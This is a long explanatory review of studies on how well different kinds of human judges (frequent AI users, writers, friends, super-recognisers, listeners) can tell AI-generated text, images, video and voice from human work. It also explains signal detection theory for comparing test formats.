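All nine readers judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote the AI articles:

| | Four readers who did not write with AI | Five readers who often did |
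|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| False alarm rate | 51.7% or 52.5% | 4.0% or 3.3% |
| Advantage | about 5 points | about 89 points |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The false alarm rates come in pairs because the paper's table and text give different figures. The five frequent users' individual rates average 3.3%, so the text is probably right for them. The discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the groups. Readers who performed near chance were almost as confident as the accurate readers, so an evaluator can't find good judges by asking people how sure they are.

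Russell and colleagues chose the five frequent users they call "experts" partly for how accurately they judged articles, which affects what the result means. One of the original five recruits, who edited AI text daily, did far better than the other four. The researchers then recruited ten more people with a similar background, all professional writers or editors who often used language models and had edited their output. These ten took a trial of five articles that at most two of the original five readers had judged correctly. Five people got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 54 out of 60.

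Four in ten frequent users qualified, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. The trial may have been too strict, since a reader who was right three times in four on such hard articles would have failed it 37% of the time. But frequent use for writing evidently doesn't guarantee skill. Evaluators can look for strong judges among frequent users, but they still need to test them.

The 92.7% also somewhat overstates the readers' skill, because the researchers picked them for doing well on that same batch. The other four batches are better evidence. The majority vote of the five readers was wrong on one of the 240 new articles in those batches, an AI article that it labeled human. With the first batch included, the vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, although individual readers sometimes did much worse.

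In their explanations, the weaker readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and assumed that people write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. The frequent users knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed stock sentence patterns, vaguely optimistic endings and invented experts who all talked alike. In the last batch, Russell and colleagues turned these clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, to write articles that avoided them. The frequent users became less confident, but their majority vote was still right on all 60 articles.

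Knowledge of this kind can go out of date. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all long superseded. The readers' skill did carry over to models they had not used. Only one of the five had experience with Claude, and o1-pro came out while the study was running. But these models came out within months of each other, so a claim about the systems of late 2026 needs readers who have worked with those systems.

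*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as readers, giving them one text at a time with a simple prompt and no web access or other tools. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. That matches Pangram, a commercial detector whose earlier version was the only detector to equal the human panel in 2025. On 200 stories that people published or models generated after the judging models' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction, so the models were not just remembering public datasets.

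AI text therefore still contains plenty of evidence of its origin, and the claim that it can't be detected at all is wrong. But that doesn't mean that people can use this evidence, as the readers of GPT-5's answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed.

Desai and colleagues also found that every model they tested had more difficulty with texts in which the ideas were human but an AI wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI's part in 81% of these texts, against 96.5% when the AI had supplied both the ideas and the prose. Some of the texts with human ideas had changed very little, and in the lightest version of one dataset the AI had altered a median of 2% of the words. A university worried about students polishing their essays with AI therefore cannot rely on hit rates for essays that an AI wrote from scratch.

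Readers' suspicions are no substitute for a test on texts whose authorship is known. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written. Its sample includes books about AI, whose readers probably use the technology a lot. The paper leaves open whether the reviewers recognize AI writing or can't tell and accuse anyway, and the two can't be separated without knowing who wrote the books.

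### Writers, teachers and other field experts

Professional writers may not be good judges of whether a machine wrote something. In Russell and colleagues' study, three of the four readers who performed close to chance worked with words. One was a writer with a professional degree or doctorate, one did transcription and editing, and one was an English tutor, copywriter and author. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots daily. None of the four used AI for writing.

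The five accurate readers were editors, proofreaders, a content writer and a language teacher, all of whom regularly wrote or edited with AI. This suggests that writing or editing skill isn't enough without AI familiarity, and that using chatbots for other things isn't enough either. Both conclusions are tentative because the study had only nine readers. The researchers recruited nobody who writes with AI every day but has no background in writing, such as a manager who drafts every email that way, so we don't know how such a person would do.

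The professionals in Ramos's review mostly fit the pattern. Surgeons, admissions readers and clinical psychologists knew their subjects well, but they were about as accurate as chance, or slightly better, at telling AI text from human text. Experienced reviewers look for weak methods and unsupported conclusions, and a fluent AI manuscript may have no more of these than a human one. The physiotherapy raters were the exception, and their experience with AI may or may not explain it.

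Field experts are better placed to judge quality. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, 27 of them students or graduates of American master's programmes in creative writing and one with a doctorate in English. Each wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of a famous author from a list of 50. Three language models did the same task under two conditions. In one, they received the same instructions as the writers. In the other, the researchers also fine-tuned them (trained them further) on each author's complete works.

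The 28 writers and 131 lay participants from Prolific then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the passage they thought was better written and the one they thought was closer to the author's style.

With prompted models, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI passage in 62%. The lay judges consistently preferred the AI's writing. In explaining their choices, lay judges tended to praise a passage for being easy to follow, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

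These numbers measure preference, because nobody asked the judges which passage a machine had written. We can still calculate how judges would have done if they had assumed that the passage they preferred was the human one. Experts using that rule would have been right 82.7% of the time against prompted models and 38% of the time after fine-tuning, so the advantage would have dropped from about +65 points to −24. Lay judges using the same rule would have been wrong more often than right. Taste can work as a detector as long as machines write worse than people, but judges get no warning when it stops working. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

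*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) uses the same kind of blind comparison and treats detectability as a separate variable. Its preregistered questions include whether readers' quality judgements correlate with how detectable a passage is as AI, and whether fine-tuning removes that correlation. This design is sound because the results can show whether detectability and preference vary independently.

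Both papers compare the AI with trained writers imitating another writer for a few hundred words. This represents commissioned work in a house style fairly well, but not a novelist's own book. The expert judges had also written the human passages. None judged their own work, but they had trained in similar writing programmes and may have favoured one another's habits. If so, their shift toward preferring the AI's writing after fine-tuning is more striking.

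A publisher who wants to know whether readers will buy AI fiction should ask readers, and a magazine that wants to know whether its editors would accept it should ask editors. A claim that AI matches expert writers should not be tested on lay judges alone, because they preferred the AI's writing even when experts saw it as clearly worse.

### People who know the author

When an AI imitates a particular person, the reference judge is usually somebody who knows that person, such as a parent who gets a message asking for money. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with strangers. A volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build five imitations on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Some were fine-tuned on the messages to capture the volunteer's style, some looked up relevant old messages before replying,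 and some did both.

Judges then saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with the five imitations, and ranked all six by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers preferred an imitation that looked up old messages but wasn't trained in the volunteer's style. Imitations of that type did worst with the friends, so a developer who used strangers to choose the best imitation would have picked one of the easiest for friends to catch. With one volunteer and twelve judges, the exact figures mean little, but this reversal is hard to explain if friends are only somewhat better than strangers at the same task. Strangers can only judge whether an answer is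 plausible for someone with that profile.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested AI imitations of 12 people in live conversation. The 114 participants, who each knew one of these people, chatted for three minutes with either that person or an AI. The strongest imitation came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a memory of past events. Participants took it for their acquaintance in 44% of chats, and accepted the real person in 70.5%. Their hit rate was therefore about 56% and their false alarm rate about 29%, an advantage of 26 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model that relied on prompting alone, passed in 25% of chats, which gave participants an advantage of about 45 points.

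People who knew the target did better than chance, but they still missed the best imitation in nearly half of the chats and rejected the real person in three out of ten. The two things that predicted accuracy were how often they texted with the target and how much experience they had with AI. Closeness did not help, and friends and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted with the target. An evaluator who recruits "family members" for a test of message fraud should therefore also ask how the family keeps in touch, since a brother who only phones may not know how the target writes.

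Wellyanto and colleagues had an AI imitate one of the researchers using ten years of messages, with that researcher's friends as judges. Each judge chatted with two partners for up to ten minutes and had to pick the one who was the researcher. The judges picked the researcher over the AI in 13 of 20 games, and the AI over another friend pretending to be the researcher in seven of ten.

Wellyanto and colleagues stress that neither result differs reliably from chance. The 95% interval for the 13 games runs from 43% to 82%, so the judges' advantage could be anywhere from −14 to +64 points. The study also had no strangers as judges, so it can't show that friends catch what strangers miss.

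An earlier round with only human players helps to explain why friends are sometimes weak judges. Groups of three who knew each other well tried to tell a friend from another friend's imitation, and they succeeded in 17 of 30 games. The group with the closest ties lost all three of its games, perhaps because close friends are also good at imitating one another. Players also had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and could lose the prize for asking what someone had given them for their last birthday. These rules keep the game interesting, but they stop friends from asking about their shared history, which is their best way of identifying each other in real life. A test of whether relatives would fall for a fraudulent message should let them ask whatever they like.

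Desai and colleagues found a similar effect of familiarity when they asked AI models to name the human author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the author of 92% of stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Software may soon be able to serve as a judge who knows the author, at least for people whose writing is widely available online.

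### Does experience with AI help in conversation?

Russell and colleagues found that readers who write with AI were far better than others at detecting AI text, while Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted success in the Turing test. The use of articles in one study and live chat in the other can't alone explain the difference, because Shi and colleagues also used live chat and found an effect of AI experience.

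Part of the answer may be how the studies measured familiarity. The category "uses chatbots often" covers people who ask for recipes as well as people who edit AI copy for a living, and Russell's daily user in finance scored close to chance. A few excellent judges would also barely raise an average. If one frequent user in twenty is right 90% of the time and the rest guess, frequent users average 52%, and a study with a few hundred participants would probably report no effect. Russell and colleagues searched for the best readers and kept those who passed, so they would have found these judges.

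The chats were also much shorter than the articles. A typical game in the first Turing test experiments had eight short messages, while the articles had around 700 words. A reader who relies on overused words and stock endings will find few of them in a chat, particularly when the prompt tells the machine to write slang. But the short chats still contained evidence, since the detector GPTZero did very well on them.

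In a conversation, the judge must also ask questions that produce useful evidence. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the participants with the most consistent success asked about current events, or about where their partner was and what was happening there. These questions require no knowledge of AI. Asking "Are you AI?" failed, and many of the trick prompts that people had heard would expose a chatbot failed because they were out of date. Some of the methods experienced users trust may therefore work less well than ordinary curious questions. The questions about current events worked because those models could not look anything up, and a system with web access would answer many of them.

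One experiment would distinguish between these explanations. Hager and colleagues have already arranged Jones and Bergen's transcripts in pairs, which someone could give to people who write with AI for a living, then retest the best scorers on new pairs. If those scorers again judged the transcripts well but did no better than others when they had to run the conversation themselves, the weak point would be their questioning. Until then, a developer who says that a chatbot passes for human with demanding judges should test it with at least two groups of judges, people who write with AI and people who know the community that the chatbot claims to come from, like the undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's games.

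## Choosing viewers and listeners to judge images, video and voice

People recognise fewer AI images than they did a few years ago. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das found that US adults identified about 71% of images from early models of Midjourney, a popular image generator, but only 54% of images from models released in 2025 or later.

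The fall from 71% to 54% is good evidence that newer AI images escape notice more often, but weaker evidence about how well people tell them from photographs. Both figures are hit rates, the share of AI images that people called AI. If people call only 20% of genuine photographs AI, a 54% hit rate still leaves a gap of 34 points. People may also have become quicker or slower to suspect a picture over those years, which would change the hit rate even if the pictures stayed the same.

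For *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, the survey firm Conjointly polled 301 US adults in September 2025. They were right about 52% of the AI images and 49% of the real ones, an advantage of one point. Other panels have done better. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report that about 12,500 people gave some 287,000 answers in Microsoft's online quiz and were right 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54% for 165 people, but its 120 images were deliberately difficult.

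Age may explain some of the differences between panels. In Conjointly's poll, the advantage was 12 points for adults under 30 and −8 for those over 64. The firm concluded that age has little effect because the difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 301 people is too small to establish that. Högemann and colleagues (2025), whose study is in Ramos's review, also found that older adults were worse at recognising AI images. The review also includes 37 children aged six to ten, who performed at or below chance and clearly worse than adults. A panel of young adults from a recruitment website would therefore be a poor basis for a claim about everyone who sees a picture, especially where the law counts children among the viewers.

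### The generator and the subject

Högemann and colleagues showed 104 adults realistic images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The participants correctly identified 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied the effect of the generator more closely. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind that people send in with insurance claims and consumer complaints, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from the description. The researchers did not pick out the best images. Each of 136 adults without forensic training then judged ten real and ten AI pictures.

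They recognised 65.4% of the AI pictures and wrongly called 35.8% of the genuine ones AI, an advantage of about 30 points. The table breaks that average down by generator and adds results for Gemini 3 Flash, one of four AI models that judged the same pictures.

| Generator | Lay adults' hit rate | Lay adults' advantage | Gemini 3 Flash's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 57 points | 100 points |
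| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 47 points | 99.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 27 points | 70 points |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 17 points | 28 points |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 15 points | 35 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 13 points | 14 points |

Tan and colleagues describe the lay adults as no better than chance on the two strongest generators, because they caught about half of those pictures. But the same people mistook only 36% of the genuine photographs for AI, so they called Gemini 3 Pro pictures AI 13 percentage points more often than real ones. Each generator received roughly 220 judgements. If these are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points either way, so the lay adults' advantage is small but probably not zero.

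Raw accuracy also makes the AI judges look worse than they were. Gemini 3 Flash was right about 63.8% of the pictures, slightly below the lay adults' 64.8%. Like the other three models, it never called a genuine photograph AI, but six in seven of the pictures it judged were AI, so its caution greatly lowered its accuracy. Measured by advantage, it beat the lay adults on every generator. It still missed 86% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro, and as a model from late 2025 it is no longer the best software judge available.

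The lay adults' mistakes also depended on what the picture showed. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of genuine receipts, compared with 27.5% of genuine photographs of faulty products. Their reasons for rejecting receipts included creases, warping and badly aligned text, which are normal on cheap thermal paper. A shop assistant who handles receipts all day would probably make this mistake less often.

Participants could also use everyday knowledge to spot a fake. One participant rejected an AI picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes because nobody would serve the two together, while all four models classified it as real with high confidence. A field expert for such images may be someone who knows the objects shown, such as an insurance claims handler, or someone who knows cameras.

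Tan and colleagues did not test either kind of expert, or any judges or lawyers. Participants wrote 98% of their explanations in Chinese, and a third of those who started the test did not finish it. The result describes volunteers who judged all 20 pictures, and it may not apply to a platform moderator who sees hundreds a day.

Portraits were the easiest subject in the Microsoft quiz, and natural and urban landscapes were the hardest. Yet Sarno and colleagues (2026), in a study that Ramos reviewed, found that 166 US adults identified AI faces less often than they would have by guessing. One likely reason for the difference is that a portrait can also include hands, clothes and a background, where a generator can make more mistakes. Anyone making a claim about "people in pictures" needs to state how much of the person the judge could see.

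### People who are unusually good with faces

Some people are consistently better than others at telling real faces from AI ones. Chow and colleagues (2026), also in Ramos's review, found this in a study of 250 adults, who averaged 61%.

Super-recognisers, people with exceptional skill at recognising faces, are obvious candidates for the stronger group. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 283 of them with 381 people of ordinary ability. The super-recognisers were better at detecting synthetic faces in both of the study's experimental designs.

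Super-recognisers qualify by being good at recognising faces, so an evaluator can recruit them before they have judged any AI images. Their first scores on those images are therefore a fair estimate of their skill, unlike the article scores that Russell and colleagues used to choose their readers.

However, Gray and colleagues used faces from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Super-recognisers might have spotted faults that newer generators no longer make, or their skill might come from a sense of how real faces vary, which would carry over better. A claim about current systems needs a new test with current faces. That test should also include people trained to spot AI faces. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the Australian National University has taught participants to recognise them, in some cases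 almost perfectly.

People may respond differently to AI faces even when they can't consciously identify them as AI. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), participants in a memory test recognised AI faces more accurately than real ones. Before using AI faces in identity parades or experiments, police forces and psychologists should therefore check that people remember AI and real faces equally well, even if a detection test shows that people can't tell them apart.

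### Artists, photographers and doctors

There is little evidence that artists and photographers are much better than other people at judging images. Högemann and colleagues found no significant effect of working in the media, experience with image editing or use of AI tools. With 104 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They would probably have noticed one as large as the gap between Russell's readers who wrote with AI and those who did not, if enough participants had the relevant experience.

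Art students did no better than many general panels. Razak (2026), in *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, showed six human and six AI artworks to 33 American-style public high school students on visual arts courses. They correctly identified half of the AI works and about 70% of the human ones. They relied on distorted anatomy and overly smooth surfaces, which good AI images no longer reliably show. Razak tested no students from outside the art courses, so the study can't show whether the courses helped.

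Art experts can also do well because they already know the human works. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60% on a test that used prestigious human works with lasting reputations and excluded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands. An art historian might have scored higher just by recognising the paintings, without being any better at recognising AI art. Evaluators who use field experts should therefore choose human works that the experts are unlikely to have seen, or ask which ones they know and leave those out.

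Abstract images lack many of the cues that people use to spot AI output, such as malformed hands, so judges have to rely on taste or on knowing how designers work. Ramos's review includes a study in which most of 34 employees of a Chinese technology company could not tell AI-made abstract wallpapers from human designs.

The field expert for synthetic medical scans is a doctor, but the review contains no test of doctors on scans. In the closest study, five medical readers, including a radiologist, a general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon, tried to tell AI from human written reports on lower-spine scans. They were right 78% of the time, but some AI reports were indistinguishable from human ones, particularly for non-specialists. With only five readers, this is weak evidence that specialty matters.

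Expertise should matter more for medical scans. A radiologist who reads spine scans every week knows what normal anatomy and scanner artifacts look like, while a general practitioner mostly reads the report. But radiologists are trained to find disease, and a synthetic scan with a plausible fracture gives them no obvious reason for doubt. An insurer worried about forged scans should test the doctors who review its claims, using scans in the format in which they arrive. A claim that no one can tell synthetic scans from real ones should be tested on radiologists in the relevant specialty, with the complete set of images and their usual viewing software. If the synthetic scans are meant for training software, the better test is whether that software works on real patients.

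### Video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, ran one of the larger tests of recent video generators. In November 2025, they showed 973 US adults, recruited with quotas for age, gender and race, 18 clips each. Half of the clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and half were human-made footage of the same topics, such as everyday health and environmental scenes. The clips played silently in a loop. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, an advantage of 25 points.

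Individual scores ran from 22% to 100%, and much of this range is luck. If everyone had the same ability, scores on 18 clips would still have a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average) of about 11 points. The actual figure was 14. Because variances add, the standard deviation of people's real ability is about

√(14² − 11.4²) ≈ 8 points.

If abilities follow a bell curve, about one person in 40 has a true accuracy of at least 79%. A panel of 973 would include about two dozen such people, so a claim that no one can tell these clips from human ones would almost certainly be false.

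Asking people how well they judge would not identify the strong judges. On average, participants predicted their score almost exactly, but they overestimated their rank by about 13 percentile points. People who used AI tools more, or who rated themselves higher on AI literacy, were more overconfident. People's confidence in a single verdict is more useful. Tan's lay adults were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated it at 7.

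*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared three ways of making video with AI. It showed 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds to 87 people with no professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video. Five designers had made the AI clips and kept the best ones. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended real footage beyond its frame, and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips AI, so they labelled Veo 3 clips as AI only 7 percentage points more often than real ones.

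Each method used a different model, so the gap between 79% and 43% could come from the models rather than the methods. The Veo 3 result also depends on six clips. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers called fewer than half of all clips AI, which suggests a slight bias towards calling clips real, although the researchers conclude that viewers had a general bias towards calling them AI. Viewers were suspicious of nature footage, judging slightly more than half of the genuine clips to be AI.

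In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people did much better, getting 75.3% right on clips that AI had made or altered. They easily noticed when AI had changed the whole visual style, but had more trouble when it had changed only part of the picture. A viewer who is good at spotting wholly synthetic clips may therefore be a weak judge of a real video with one object replaced. Someone who knew the original scene would be a better judge of that video.

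People may not notice anything odd when they are just watching. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched 80 clips, half of them AI-generated. Their gaze patterns did not differ between real and AI clips.

### Voice

Voice tests can have listeners judge whether a recording is AI or whether it is a particular person. Barrington and colleagues (2025) asked 294 adults about AI clones of real voices and concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify them. According to Sarfraz and colleagues, listeners who judged identity took the clone for the real person about 80% of the time. A fraudster mainly needs the listener to mistake who is speaking, and most people who answer the phone never consider whether the voice is AI.

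Lavan and colleagues (2025) tested 50 native English speakers in the UK and found that, under certain conditions, listeners could not accurately tell AI voices from genuine recordings. However, Ramos estimates that accuracy in this study and in Barrington's was reliably above 50%. In the only other voice study in the review, 36 native Korean speakers were right 75.4% of the time. Ramos concludes that people are better at judging voices than images or text, but three voice studies are weak evidence for that.

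Machines did much worse at conversation, at least in 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test on nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with each system in a studio. Then 397 people listened to recordings in an online game and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine.

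Listeners took the systems for human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system. They accepted real people as human in 87% of English conversations and 70% of Chinese ones, so the gap was at least 39 percentage points even for the best system. Li and colleagues had made it easier for the systems to pass by discarding recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, removing many human conversations that contained interruptions, and evening out the pauses.

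The systems scored close to people on logic and on remembering the conversation, but their delivery was easier to tell from a person's. Their rhythm was mechanical, they stressed the wrong words, and their speech had few hesitations or audible breaths. Native speakers of the language should be good judges of these features. Fluent second-language listeners might mistake more machines for people, and Li and colleagues had participants choose the language they would judge in.

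Experience with AI also helped. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Younger listeners also did better, and they tend to use AI more, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from age. The safest panel for testing a claim that a voice system passes for human with demanding judges would be native speakers who regularly talk to such systems.

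The systems in this test are more than a year old, so its success rates are out of date. A new test would still need human speakers for comparison, because listeners failed to identify 30% of the real people speaking Chinese as human.

### Clip length, picture quality and knowing the person

A longer clip gives a viewer more chances to notice a fault. Suppose that each ten-second shot has a 20% chance of containing a fault that the viewer would notice, and that faults in different shots are independent. A viewer would then catch a single shot 20% of the time and a one-minute video of six shots

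1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

of the time. An evaluator who tests ordinary viewers on ten-second clips can therefore say little about how they would do with a film. The same applies to voices, since one sentence gives a listener little chance to notice flat intonation.

Short clips should also narrow the gap between strong and weak judges, because they give skilled judges less to examine. If a company tests experts on a few seconds of video and they do no better than the public, it has not shown that experts would fail to recognize longer videos from the same system as AI output.

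Low resolution and heavy compression probably hinder some kinds of expert more than others. Someone who looks for odd textures or edges needs the fine detail they remove. Someone who looks for implausible content, such as burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, can still spot it in a thumbnail. Compression also damages genuine pictures, so viewers who take blur or warping as a sign of AI will mistake more of them for AI output.

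Sarfraz's viewers saw sharp 1080p video, while Tan's saw pictures no more than 450 pixels high and could not zoom in. Tan and colleagues chose these limits to match the websites where people settle small disputes, so they suit a claim about those websites. Forensic examiners would normally ask for the original file, so a test of the claim that examiners can't tell the difference should give them that file.

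People who know the person shown can use evidence that a stranger lacks. A friend may know that the person never owned that coat or was abroad on the day of the video. If Shi and colleagues' finding on text messages also holds for cloned voices, how often two relatives speak would matter more than how close they are. A test of whether families would fall for a cloned voice should therefore recruit people together with a relative they regularly phone, clone the relative's voice with consent, and play the clone over an ordinary phone line, since that is how they normally hear it.

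## Deciding what the judges are told and how they compare

When a relative phones, people rarely wonder whether the voice is real. In a listening test, researchers tell participants that some of the voices are clones, and participants then listen for them. The same people will probably catch more clones in the test than on the phone, so the test is weak evidence about phone calls unless participants know only what they would know when answering a real call.

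Most tests use one of four formats, which direct different amounts of the judge's attention to the question of who made the item.

| Format | What the judge knows | A similar situation in ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | An AI made one of these two items and a person made the other | A mother gets messages from two numbers, each claiming to be her son |
| Single-item judgement | An AI made some of the items, perhaps this one | A teacher checks an essay that a colleague finds suspicious |
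| General warning | AI items may turn up, but spotting them is not the main task | A bank has sent its customers a leaflet about cloned voices |
| Unprompted exposure | Nothing about AI | Most reading, viewing and phoning |

Each step down the table gives judges less help. If judges can't pick out the AI item in a forced choice, they will rarely notice it when nobody has told them to look for one, although people in ordinary life may have more time or know the supposed author. Success in a forced choice is much weaker evidence that people would notice the item unprompted.

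Some tests don't fit into a single row. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone to name the humans. The participants didn't know how many humans were in each chat, so identifying one member didn't let them be sure about the others.

Format names can also mislead. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, warn that researchers sometimes call a single-item test a forced choice because the judge has to press one of two buttons, and they cite one of Kopiez's own papers as an example. The test is a forced choice only if the judge has both items to compare.

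### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates a judge's skill from the judge's readiness to answer "AI". Electrical engineers developed it in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon used it to study hearing. In a typical experiment, listeners heard bursts of noise, some of which contained a faint tone, and said after each burst whether they had heard a tone. A listener who always answered "yes" would never miss a tone, even with poor hearing.

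The theory assumes that each item gives the judge an impression of how AI-like it is, and that the impressions from each source form a bell curve along this scale. The two curves overlap because some human texts seem more AI-like than some AI texts. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge can do no better than guess.

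The judge also picks a threshold on the line and answers "AI" for every item above it. A cautious judge sets the threshold high, so it misses many AI items but rarely labels human work as AI. A suspicious judge with the same d′ sets it low, catching more AI items but also mislabeling more human work.

Both sensitivity and bias can be worked out from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

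d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where c measures the bias. It is zero if the threshold lies midway between the two curves, positive if the judge leans towards "human", and negative if the judge leans towards "AI". The same two formulas appear in *Flowers in the Attic*, an experiment on seeing faces and flowers in visual noise.

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a paper on how people judge sentences, gives a small worked example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. If those were verdicts on AI and human texts, the hit rate would be 80% and the false alarm rate 40%, so d′ would be 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 and c would be about −0.29, a slight lean towards answering "AI".

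The advantage (hit rate minus false alarm rate) depends on the judge's threshold, while d′ does not. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 has a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 31%, an advantage of 38 points. If the same judge accuses only when the signs are very strong, lowering the false alarm rate to 2.3%, the hit rate falls to 16% and the advantage to 14 points. The advantage is therefore better for measuring how judges perform under particular conditions, and d′ is better for estimating how they could perform under others.

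Counting only how often people take the AI for a human doesn't show whether they can tell the two apart. Li and colleagues, who tested speech systems one recording at a time, treated a success rate above 50% as a sign that listeners could not distinguish the system from a person. But their listeners accepted real English speakers as human 87% of the time. A system that passed for human in 51% of English recordings would have met the standard even though listeners accepted it 36 percentage points less often than real speakers. Very suspicious listeners might accept only 40% of the people and 40% of the machines, and the system would then fail although they couldn't tell it from a person. The 50% threshold makes sense in a forced choice, where the AI's win rate and the human's must add up to 100%.

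### Converting between the formats

Suppose that a judge has a d′ of 1 and no bias. On single items, the threshold lies half a standard deviation from the centre of each curve, so the judge is right with probability

Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In a forced choice the judge has two impressions and calls the more AI-like item the AI. The difference between the two impressions averages d′. Because the variances of independent impressions add, its standard deviation is √2. The judge is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

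Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.707) ≈ 76%.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Unbiased accuracy on single items | Accuracy in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

Vision researchers such as Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, use a d′ of 1 as the detection threshold whether judges see single items or pairs. No single accuracy figure could serve as the threshold for both. If two studies both report 65% accuracy, the judges who saw single items had a d′ of about 0.8, and those who saw pairs had one of about 0.5. A developer who compared only the accuracy figures would wrongly conclude that the two systems were equally hard to spot.

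The conversion makes two of Jones and Bergen's Turing tests comparable. In the test with one witness at a time, interrogators had a hit rate of 50.3% against GPT-4 and a false alarm rate of 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. In the three-party test, undergraduates were 55% accurate against LLaMA-3.1 with the persona prompt, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.16. The interrogators' sensitivity was low in both tests, and lower against LLaMA.

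These calculations rely on the simple theory, which real judges don't always fit. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, people were clearly better at finding the AI's answer than the human's, even though identifying one answer in a pair also identifies the other. Perhaps they had a clearer idea of what AI writing looks like than of what human writing does. An evaluator should report the exact question and, for a claim that matters, ask both versions with separate groups of judges.

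Forced choice removes the judge's lean towards "human" or "AI", since the judge must label one item in each pair "human" and the other "AI". However, some judges favour the item on the left or the one they saw first, which the evaluator can deal with by randomising the positions.

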